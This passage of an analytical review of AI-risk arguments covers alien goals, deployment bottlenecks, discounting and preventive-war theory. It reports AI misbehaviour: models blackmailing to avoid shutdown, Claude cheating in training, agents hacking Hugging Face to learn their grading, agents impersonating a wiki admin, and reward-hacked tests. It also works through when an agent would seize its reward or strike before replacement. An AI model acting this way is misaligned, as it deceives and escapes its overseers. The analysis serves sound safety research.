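The claims that AI copies human vices and that training produces goals nobody chose lead to different predictions. For example, an AI agent that runs a port might have plenty of money, no rivals and no threat of replacement. If it has learned coercion from human texts, as Sornette and colleagues argue, it should behave fairly well, because the scarcity and threats that bring out coercion are missing. If it has a goal that nobody chose and that has no natural limit, it will still take whatever serves that goal as soon as it can do so safely. The harm may also not resemble any familiar crime. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence might preserve humanity in an edited form that it prefers, much as people might edit the mosquitoes that kill children.

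The remedies differ too. Gentler training texts, tests under pressure and legal limits on owners make sense against vices that AI systems copy from humans. They would do less about goals that nobody chose, which arise because developers can reward behaviour but cannot directly set what a model pursues. Yudkowsky and Soares want developers to stop rushing towards superintelligence because they think the right kind of concern for people is too specific to instil in a hurry.

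The experiments in which models resorted to blackmail are consistent with both views. A model that blackmails an executive to avoid shutdown is acting as a cornered person might, but Bostrom's thesis also predicts self-preservation. A better test would be whether models misbehave in pursuit of something no person would want. As of late 2025, Carlsmith had seen no especially worrying case of this. Models had deceived people and resisted shutdown, but mostly for recognisable ends such as finishing a task, being helpful or surviving.

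In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith treated the lack of such cases as evidence against the fear of alien goals. Many people drew pessimistic lessons from Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and he thinks they should also learn from how few similar cases have followed. This is reasonable, but Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly making a claim about systems much more capable than any that existed then, with far more options open to them. Much of today's evidence therefore has little bearing on their claim, which makes it hard to test before it matters.

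### Amodei's account of model motives

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a middle position in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He rejects both the idea that a trained model could never turn on people and the idea that training must produce a power-seeker. He thinks the second idea mistakes "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. In his view, the pessimists assume that a model pursues one narrow goal single-mindedly, but he says Anthropic's research shows that models are messier than that. Like Marks and colleagues, he thinks post-training mostly selects among human-like "personas" that a model already has.

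Human-like motives could still have very strange results. Amodei suggests that a model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or conclude from the way people treat animals that humanity deserves extermination. It might decide that it is inside a video game and must defeat all the other players. Even a desire for power could be part of a persona, as it is in people who enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything their plots might achieve. These examples blur the line between copied vices and alien goals, because a motive drawn from human culture may end up unlike any ordinary human motive.

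One of Amodei's cases gives this account some experimental support. Anthropic's researchers told Claude not to cheat in its training environments, some of which made cheating possible. Claude cheated anyway and then began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei's explanation is that it had come to see itself as a "bad person". The researchers then invited Claude to cheat whenever it could, saying that this would help them understand the environments, and Amodei reports that the other destructive behavior stopped. A machine that cared only about its score would have had no reason to behave differently elsewhere because of what cheating implied about its character.

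In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei wants to shape a model's character through a constitution, a document of principles that developers use throughout post-training. He then wants developers to look inside the model to check whether it has that character, monitor it in use, and be required by law to disclose what they find. He is optimistic that this combination can work, although he worries about the least responsible companies. His company sells these models, so his optimism deserves more caution than his frank descriptions of their failures.

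### Less time to notice a wrong goal

Researchers who see AI goals as the main danger also have a reason to fear speed, because it gives people less time to notice that a goal is wrong. Amodei expects powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If a team needs six hours to discover that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal and stop it, an agent that takes 20 actions an hour will have taken 120 by then, and one 100 times as fast will have taken 12,000. The team would have to stop the faster agent within 3.6 minutes to limit it to 120 actions.

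A wrong goal may also stay hidden for a long time. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It cooperates with people because this gets it more digits. If it ever expects to get more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour will change at once, and people will have seen no warning in its earlier conduct. Tests before release may not expose such an agent. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests. When researchers altered another model's internal activity so that it no longer believed it was being tested, it behaved worse.

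A sudden jump in capability would make detection harder still, even if the agent acted no faster. Carlsmith compares the problem to working with a digital copy of a human brain. Its makers could get to know it well before giving it an important job, and they would be foolish to give it a drug that boosted its intelligence and altered its psychology on the day it started. He would rather developers hold an AI system's capability steady while they test it and gradually give it more freedom.

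Even if goals are the main danger, speed therefore does more than amplify their good or bad effects. The compulsory delays that Sornette and colleagues recommend would give people more time to look for a wrong goal, but would do little to stop an agent that behaved well until it had passed every check.

### Disaster without an alien goal

The main objection to this view is that ordinary goals could be enough for a disaster. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) assumes that no AI agent has an insatiable goal, that many people and institutions continue to share power, and that change stays slow enough for people to engage with it. AI could still contribute to cyberattacks, disinformation, the spread of biological weapons and mass unemployment. Bales argues that these harms could make one another much worse, and that together they might destroy humanity's long-term prospects.

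Even a single attack can be expensive. Bales cites the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Harms might also make each other worse. Suppose an attack on hospital computers would do 10 units of damage alone and a wave of false medical advice would do 5. If both happened at once, patients could not check the advice with their doctors, and the total damage might be 40 units instead of 15.

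Giving each agent a decent goal would not necessarily prevent this. Imagine two hospitals that each use an AI agent to keep their own patients supplied with a drug. When they hear a rumour of a shortage, both agents order twice as much, because an agent that held back would risk leaving its own patients without the drug. The warehouse empties and a third hospital runs out. Neither goal was alien or malicious, and a conscientious human buyer might have done the same.

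A defender of the goals view could answer that both agents did have the wrong goal, because it left out everyone else's patients. But if every disaster counts as proof of a wrong goal, the view no longer predicts anything. Even if both agents cared about all the patients, each would still need to know what the other had ordered.

A better reply is that the hospitals can recover. They can ration the drug and change their agents' instructions the next morning, whereas an agent with an insatiable goal has a reason to prevent any such correction. Bales assumes a pace of change that gives people time to make such repairs, although they may fail to use it. His assumption that power stays divided is also open to doubt. Amodei points out that AI companies train their systems in similar ways and may derive them from a very small number of base models, so systems meant to keep one another in check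 could fail together. Even a few bad copies might do great damage where attack is easier than defence. Bales presents his scenario as a danger to consider alongside an AI takeover, and he claims only that it is plausible enough to investigate.

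## The view that the physical and social world slows harm

AI systems may compute thousands of times faster than humans can think, but most harms require more than computation. Somebody usually has to buy materials, move goods, win a victim's trust or get an organisation to change how it works, and faster chips do little to shorten those steps. People who stress this point accept that AI is "orders of magnitude faster" at computing but deny that harm will speed up nearly as much.

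Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades. This is their median forecast, and they admit they can't be certain of it.

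### From invention to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that are often lumped together as AI progress. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which its use spreads. Invention can come in sudden jumps, but the other three depend on how quickly people and institutions change their habits.

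Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly affected productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Generative AI spread quickly by some measures, since 40% of American adults were using it by August 2024. But most of them used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

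People adopt AI most slowly where mistakes do serious damage. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no damage. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but they took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Hospitals have also had reason to be cautious. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

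In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, which gives society many chances to intervene. An agent would also have to do minor jobs well before anyone trusted it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it ran anything important. This argument answers fears of a machine that takes orders too literally better than it answers Bostrom's pi-calculating agent, which would deceive people by doing every minor job well. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that kind of deception as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems to catch it.

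Criminals, however, can skip most of these stages. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that an attacker needn't go through slow organisational adoption to cause harm. Slow adoption therefore protects people mainly against careless use by hospitals, banks and other established organisations. For deliberate misuse, their case depends on the physical and social steps an attacker still has to complete, and on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do.

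### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

Here *f* is the share of the original working time that software can accelerate, and *s* is how many times faster that share runs. Suppose a job takes 90 hours of computer work and 10 hours of physical work. Software that runs 1,000 times as fast cuts the 90 hours to about five minutes, but the 10 hours of physical work remain, so the whole job is only about 10 times as fast. Software that runs a million times as fast would save only about five more minutes.

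| Share that software can accelerate (*f*) | Overall speed-up when *s* = 1,000 | Limit, however fast the software |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 91 times | 100 times |
| 0.999 | 500 times | 1,000 times |

Physical violence has a low *f* because an assault or an invasion consists mostly of moving bodies, vehicles and weapons. Purely digital harm, such as copying stolen files or flooding someone with threats, has an *f* close to 1. Many crimes fall in between. In fraud, for example, software can write a message in a second, but the victim may need three weeks to start trusting the sender.

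When *f* is close to 1, a small change in it has a large effect on the speed-up. Raising *f* from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the speed-up from 91 times to 500. Anyone forecasting the pace of cybercrime therefore needs to know how much of the work still requires a person, which is hard to estimate.

Amdahl's law gives the time needed to finish one job but doesn't account for how many jobs run at once. A thousand copies of an AI agent could each spend three weeks befriending a different victim, so a thousand frauds would take no longer than one. A bottleneck limits scale only if the copies have to share it, as they would if they all needed the same laboratory. It can still protect people by leaving time to intervene, since someone may notice the harm during ten hours of physical work.

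Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that few considered infrastructure, institutions or politics, which could all be obstacles to harm. That is a fair criticism of the papers, but it doesn't show how much these obstacles would slow harm.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Some direct evidence comes from biology, where AI models now outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether that knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) switched off. The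 other had only the web. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together simulate the work of producing a virus, with almost no guidance beyond safety training and a lesson in using AI models.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If beginners lacked only strong written answers, the group with AI should have done much better.

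However, the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Even ten successes with AI against five without would not have been statistically significant. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. But the AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, so a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

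The participants' accounts suggest why the benefit was small. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical steps. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The models also often gave wrong technical details on one task, so part of what held the novices back was a weakness that a better model could correct, rather than a physical bottleneck.

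The age of the models is therefore the trial's most serious limitation. Developers have released much stronger ones since mid-2025, and no comparable trial has tested them. Hong and colleagues also studied novices working alone, so their result is weak evidence about trained scientists, teams or people who can pay an expert. However, the trial provided a fully equipped laboratory, which made the work easier in that respect than it would be for a real attacker. Nine beginners also finished the core sequence. A success rate of about 6% is not very reassuring if many people try to cause a harm so severe that one success would be a disaster.

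### Why defenders may gain from the same tools

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can build a model that nobody can misuse. Someone who wants to steal passwords can ask a model to write a persuasive email, and the model has no information showing whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, safer browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for dangerous materials. These defences work whether the attacker is a person, a person using AI or an AI agent acting against its developer's wishes.

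Kapoor and Narayanan also expect defenders to use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers find them. Google has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that fuzzing tools have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match, and that criminals could download them freely. The tools still came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders know their own systems better and have deeper access to them.

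But defenders must also repair the flaws they find, and Amdahl's law applies to repairs too. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack and a repair each take ten days, and that software can speed up 99% of the attack but only half of the repair. The other half of the repair is spent testing the new version and persuading managers to let the system go offline. If the software does its share 1,000 times as fast, the attack takes less than three hours and the repair still takes about five days. The attacker therefore gains far more from the same tool, unless the defender found the flaw first.

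Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition. They write that attackers briefly had a huge advantage in the early years of internet worms, when 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. They consider schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk today. The journalist Derek Thompson argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that such dangers might justify extraordinary government action, including restrictions on what AI companies can release. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay the dangers only briefly, and that governments should spend on stronger defences instead. They admit that the American government has done poorly at this so far, so their optimism about defence depends on work that many institutions have yet to do.

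### The agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Many AI safety researchers saw the attack as a crisis of alignment, while many security specialists blamed a neglect of basic precautions. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor took a middle position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the attack, but that the problem of controlling more capable agents remains unsolved. They want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and they are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up if companies and governments invest in it.

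The attack is hard to reconcile with their earlier claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. These agents did their damage during testing, before the slow process of selling a product to cautious customers could restrain them. A defender could reply that connecting an agent to real computers counts as deployment, but that can happen in an afternoon, so we can't judge its speed by the decades electricity took to spread.

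The incident also weakens the argument from market forces. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to keep people in control mostly because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be profitable. They now want standards for how AI companies are run, to move them away from a "move fast and break things" attitude. This is consistent with their wider view, since they always wanted regulation to support the market, but it is a concession that friction inside AI companies won't appear by itself.

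### Harm through people, money and existing weapons

An AI agent without hands can still get physical work done by deceiving or paying people. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes security tests at Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents invented human identities and used them for social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). OpenAI's agents, using an old German-language wiki as a message board, created an account that seemed to belong to the wiki's administrator. They replaced a Latin "e" in the name with a nearly identical Cyrillic letter.

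Existing weapons remove another bottleneck because the slow work of making and moving them is already done. Suppose that planning and approving an air strike takes 60 hours and bringing the weapons within range takes 40. Software that plans 1,000 times as fast makes the whole process only 2.5 times as fast. If the weapons are already within range and need one hour to arrive, the same software cuts the total from 61 hours to just over one, which is about 58 times as fast. Violence has a low *f* only if the total includes preparations, which armies make in peacetime.

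Armed forces may also adopt AI faster than hospitals do. A Lawfare article argues that war rewards even small advantages in speed and that military purchasing rules allow fast-tracked contracts. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their case for slow diffusion is not a reason to expect slow adoption in war.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is more convincing where harm depends on deceiving or hiring people, because accomplices hesitate, banks can hold payments, and a recruit may go to the police. They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But a fraudster who can reach enough people doesn't need to be exceptionally persuasive. Suppose AI agents send a million messages a day, 1 recipient in 1,000 does as they ask, and 1 in 10,000 reports them. The first day produces 1,000 accomplices and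 100 reports. Sending so many messages makes up for the recipients who refuse, but it also gives the authorities many more chances to discover the scheme, if someone connects the reports.

### Harm that builds up slowly

Bottlenecks help least against exploitation that can happen gradually. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* that harm may come from swarms of AI agents that each pose little risk and become dangerous only "over time and in the aggregate". A bank that blocks suspicious transfers might miss 10,000 agents that each overcharge a customer by a few pence.

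Narayanan and Kapoor share much of this concern. They think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, surveillance and worsening conditions at work matter more than sudden catastrophe, because people and organisations will use AI to pursue their own interests and so amplify existing problems. Sornette and colleagues hold a similar view but expect the change to come much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media. When a car's brakes fail, investigators can usually trace the crash to the maker, but researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act.

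Proponents of this view cite the Industrial Revolution as one comparison, but it brought harsh working conditions and exploitation even though it took decades. Its slower pace gave governments time to pass factory laws, but many workers spent their whole lives in the mills before those laws helped them.

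## The two views of foresight

Arguments about speed don't settle the claim's third part, that AI systems would lack the foresight that sometimes restrains people. This is a worry only if an agent becomes safer as it looks further ahead. Some researchers think the most dangerous AI systems would instead be the ones that plan furthest ahead. They have proposed banning such systems or training them to be short-sighted.

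Much of the disagreement concerns the weight an agent gives to later consequences, which economists express as a discount factor. This is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the value an agent places on a payoff one period later, relative to the same payoff now. At a discount factor of 0.9 per year, £100 next year is worth £90 today, and £100 in ten years is worth about £35. At 0.1, £100 next year is worth £10, and £100 in ten years is worth almost nothing. A discount rate measures the same preference inversely, so an impatient person has a low discount factor and a high discount rate.

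### Impatient children and later crime

In 1966, almost every 13-year-old at school in the Stockholm area said whether they would rather have 900 kronor now (about $140 in 2013 prices) or 9,000 kronor in five years. Waiting would have earned them 58% a year, so only a very impatient child should have taken the smaller sum. About 13% preferred the 900 kronor, and roughly half of those were certain.

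Åkerlund, Golsteyn and colleagues (2014), in *Time Preferences and Criminal Behavior*, linked the answers of 13,606 children to official records. They focused on 6,749 boys, because males commit most crime. About 29% of the boys had at least one conviction between the ages of 15 and 31. Boys who were certain they would wait for the larger sum were 9.3 percentage points less likely to have a conviction than boys who were certain they would take the money now. This comparison adjusts for intelligence and the parents' income and education. The researchers describe the difference as 32%, dividing 9.3 points by the average rate for all the boys. Compared with the impatient boys' own higher rate, the reduction is closer to a quarter.

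The result gives limited support to the idea that foresight restrains people. Boys who would "probably" have taken the money now did no worse than the patient ones, so the risk seems to be concentrated among the most impatient. Impatience was a better predictor of whether boys offended than of how many crimes they committed. Its association with crime was about a third as strong as that of intelligence, and it shrank by about 40% when the researchers allowed for years of schooling. Most of the evidence is about theft, since the 2.1-point difference in violent crime between the most patient and the most impatient boys could be due to chance.

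*A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (2011), by a team led by the psychologists Terrie Moffitt and Avshalom Caspi of Duke University, reports on a study that followed 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972–73 until they were 32. Teachers, parents, observers and the participants rated signs of poor self-control, such as acting before thinking, giving up easily and having difficulty waiting for a turn. Children with less self-control were more likely to have a criminal conviction as adults, even after the researchers allowed for IQ and social class. This pattern held across the whole range of self-control, including among children who scored above average.

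The same team studied 500 pairs of non-identical twins in Britain. The twin with less self-control at age five was more likely to behave antisocially at 12. Family income and neighbourhood can't explain this difference because twins share them, but genes might, since non-identical twins differ genetically. The Dunedin ratings also measure something different from the Swedish question. A child who hits first and regrets it later may predict the consequences well and care about them, but still fail to hold back.

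*Value preference in forensic population*, a systematic review of discounting among offenders, found two long-term studies with opposing results. One followed 213 paroled men with substance-use disorders, for 14 months on average, and found no link between impatience and later crime. All of these men had already offended, so the result fits the Swedish finding that impatience matters more for starting crime than for continuing it. *Episodic Future Thinking about the Ideal Self Induces Lower Discounting* offers some experimental support for a causal effect. It reports that people who imagined their ideal future selves discounted less and were less inclined to cheat.

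Distant punishment may not deter people who give little weight to the future. Åkerlund and colleagues cite research by Lee and McCrary on young people in Florida, where penalties rise sharply at 18. Offending fell only slightly at that age, as one would expect if offenders care little about future years in prison.

All this research mostly counts people who get caught, and a patient embezzler may avoid conviction for decades. Åkerlund and colleagues recognised this problem and checked their results against child-welfare records, which included reports from schools, parents and shopkeepers. The main results held up, but such reports are more likely to cover shoplifting than well-planned fraud. The human evidence shows that impatience goes with the common crimes of young men, but it doesn't establish whether patience prevents crimes that take planning.

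### Why patience can sustain cooperation

Game theory gives one reason why foresight might restrain even a completely selfish agent. Suppose two traders deal with each other every week, and each can be honest or cheat. If both are honest, each earns *R* = 3. If one cheats an honest partner, the cheater earns *T* = 5 and the partner gets nothing. If both cheat, each earns only *P* = 1. In this game, called the prisoner's dilemma, a trader earns more in any single week by cheating, whatever the other does.

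Repetition changes the calculation. Suppose each trader is honest until the other cheats, and from then on cheats every week. With a discount factor of δ per week, the two options are worth:

honesty = *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R* ÷ (1 − δ)

cheating = *T* + δ*P* + δ²*P* + … = *T* + δ*P* ÷ (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that honesty pays at least as well when *R* ≥ (1 − δ)*T* + δ*P*. Rearranged, the condition is:

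δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*)

With these payoffs, the threshold discount factor is (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14, so a patient trader keeps his word. An impatient trader with a discount factor of 0.3 cheats, because honesty is worth about 4.3 to him and cheating about 5.4.

The result holds only if the partner can notice cheating and respond to it. It also requires that neither trader knows which week will be the last. A known last week gives both a reason to cheat in it, which removes the reason for honesty in the week before, and so on back to the start. Even when these conditions are met, patience makes cooperation possible but not certain, because if both traders expect to be cheated, both will cheat, however patient they are.

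### What happens when agents act faster

Suppose now that the traders deal continuously and that a victim needs some time *L* to discover the cheating. Let *r* be the discount rate, so that a payoff after time *t* counts for only e^(−*rt*) of its value. A cheat earns at the rate *T* until discovery and at the rate *P* from then on. Of the present value of an endless steady income, the share that arrives before discovery is 1 − e^(−*rL*). Honesty therefore pays at least as well when:

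*R* ≥ *T*(1 − e^(−*rL*)) + *P*e^(−*rL*)

which rearranges to:

e^(−*rL*) ≥ (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*)

With the same payoffs, a trader stays honest only if *rL* is at most about 0.69. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that holds even if discovery takes nearly 14 years. A trader who needed the 58% annual return in the Swedish question (which makes *r* about 0.46) would cheat if discovery took more than about 18 months.

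This condition does not depend on how fast the traders act. If both deal 50 times as fast, *T*, *R* and *P* per hour all rise 50-fold, so the ratio stays the same. Faster AI agents therefore have no more reason to cheat than slower ones if discovery takes the same number of hours. Quicker audits would make honesty more attractive.

However, the victim of a fast cheat still loses 50 times as much before discovery. The calculation also assumes that the agents discount future rewards by elapsed time. Reinforcement learning often discounts by the step instead, giving the reward from each later action a little less weight. An agent trained this way would discount each hour of delay more heavily as it sped up, and at 50 times the speed, the 18-month limit would shrink to 11 days.

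### Why violence might not pay an AI system

Fighting also destroys things that both sides want. In a 1995 paper, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon started from this fact to explain why states fight at all. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses worth 10 whoever won. Each then expects to gain 40 from fighting. Any split of the prize that gives each side between 40 and 60 is better for both than war, so two sides that predict their losses accurately have a reason to settle.

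The same reasoning could apply to an AI system seeking money, computers or electricity. It could earn them by working and trading, while violence would provoke people to retaliate and might destroy the power stations it depended on. A system that released a deadly virus would disrupt its own supplies and give every survivor a reason to shut it down. If AI systems became so powerful that people could no longer retaliate, harming people would be safer for them but also less useful, because people would seldom be in their way. Similarly, modern governments rarely have a reason to fight hunter-gatherers, who do not threaten them.

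Farmers and settlers often drove hunter-gatherers out to take their land, even when they didn't see them as a threat, so the comparison with hunter-gatherers is less reassuring than it seems. Deterrence may also work better in human societies than among purely calculating agents, because most people never seriously consider murder or fraud, and many will go out of their way to punish those who commit them. If police officers, judges and auditors obeyed the rules only when it benefited them, someone would have to watch them too. The argument that AI systems would avoid violence out of self-interest is therefore strongest while people still hold real power and most of those who enforce the rules believe in them.

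### Foresight as a tool of harm

The worst human crimes have often required extensive planning. In January 1942, senior Nazi officials met at Wannsee, near Berlin, to coordinate the deportation and murder of Europe's Jews. The hijackers who attacked the United States on 11 September 2001 had started flying lessons more than a year earlier. People without patience or persistence would have struggled to carry out either plan. The perpetrators planned far ahead, but they either disregarded their victims' suffering or considered it a success.

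Joe Carlsmith makes foresight a central condition of danger in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He is concerned with systems that combine advanced capabilities with agentic planning and strategic awareness. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model gives a reasonably accurate picture of the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. A system that could not make such predictions would have no reason to plan for power, even if, as Bostrom argues, power would help with almost any goal.

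In Carlsmith's account, foresight alone is not enough for an AI system to disempower humanity. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the later steps of his argument, in which some capable systems with the wrong objectives seek power, and this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity. A system with good objectives might predict just as well and leave its off switch alone. People might also stop a system with bad objectives early on.

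In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues direct their proposals at long-term planning agents. They are most concerned about reinforcement-learning agents that plan over long periods far better than people do. If developers tell such an agent to maximise a reward that they might withhold, it has a strong incentive to remove people from the process if it gets the chance. The researchers think long-term planning agents in general also have an incentive to deceive people and resist control.

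An example with invented figures shows why planning ahead matters. An agent receives 10 units of reward a day from its supervisors. If it spent one day taking control of its own reward, it would receive nothing that day and 20 units every day after. With a discount factor of δ, obedience is worth 10 ÷ (1 − δ) and taking control is worth 20δ ÷ (1 − δ), so taking control is worth more when δ is above 0.5. In the trading game, a discount factor above the same threshold made honesty the better choice.

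The threat of punishment can still restrain this agent. If an attempt to take control succeeds with probability *p* and people permanently switch the agent off when it fails, the agent gains from trying only when *p*δ is above 0.5. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, its chance of success must be above about 56%. Like Bostrom's pi-calculating agent, it may therefore behave well until its chances are high enough. Cohen and colleagues warn that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in sufficiently capable agents.

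Because Cohen and colleagues distrust such tests, they propose banning developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and having governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also want developers to report relevant work, according to a database abstract of their article. *Position* (2025) argues instead for regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously, which inspectors might find easier to observe than how far ahead an agent plans.

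The case for a ban is strongest for agents that pursue reward. But developers can reward an agent's behaviour without making reward its goal. An agent whose goal is to finish a particular task by Friday might plan very well and still have much less reason to take control of its supervisors than one that pursues reward.

### Patience as a reason to attack

Fearon's theory also explains how patient, well-informed states can fight although both would prefer a settlement. In one version, the balance of power is shifting and nobody can enforce agreements. Suppose a prize is worth 100 in every period, and the winner of a war keeps all of it for good. War costs each side 10 once. State A is growing stronger, so state B's chance of winning falls from 0.5 now to 0.1 from the next period onwards.

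An income of 100 every period forever is worth 100 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1,000 at a discount factor of 0.9. If B fights now, it expects 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490. If B waits, A could fight in the next period and expect 0.9 × 1,000 − 10 = 890, so A will accept no less than that. This leaves B at most 110 of the 1,000, which is worth 99 after one period's discounting. Even if A offers B the entire prize of 100 in the first period, B can expect at most 199 from waiting. If A can make take-it-or-leave-it demands, as in Fearon's own model, B can expect at most 181.

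The same calculation gives different answers for other discount factors:

| Discount factor | B's expected gain from fighting now | Most that B can expect from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 102 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 115 |
| 0.7 | 157 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 490 | 199 |

When the discount factor is above about 0.62, no offer A can make in the first period will stop B from attacking. An impatient B would take the generous offer and ignore what comes later.

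B can have reason to attack because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once A is stronger, even if it neither hates A nor fears an invasion. Both states know the odds and understand each other's motives, so better predictions would not prevent the war. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

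*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to governments competing to build superintelligence, and argues that this competition creates a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack before one of them succeeds. The theory could also apply to an AI system whose developer plans to replace it. The system is in B's position if it has some power to resist now but will have none later, and if it cares about what happens after its replacement and not only about today's task.

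Speed matters more when an attacker can finish the contest in one blow. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Repeated dealings cannot deter either from shooting, however much they value the future, because a dead man cannot retaliate. For a single dispute between states, he shows that no peaceful settlement is self-enforcing if the attacker's advantage is too large. When each side's losses from fighting equal a tenth of the prize, this happens if striking first gives a state more than a 20-percentage-point better chance of winning than striking second. A cyberattack that disabled a rival's defences within seconds could create an advantage that large.

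Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars. European leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914, when they believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first. He thinks it more likely that such advantages leave less room for agreement and so make other disputes more dangerous.

### Training agents to be short-sighted

If long-term planning is dangerous, developers could try to train agents that do not learn to plan for distant rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested one such method at Google DeepMind, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to value an action partly for the rewards that follow several steps later. MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. A human or automated overseer adds to that reward according to how useful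 the action seems for the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but training encourages only the steps that the overseer judges in advance to be sensible.

The method targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three deliberately simple settings:

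- **Writing code:** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, according to separate tests that it had not seen.
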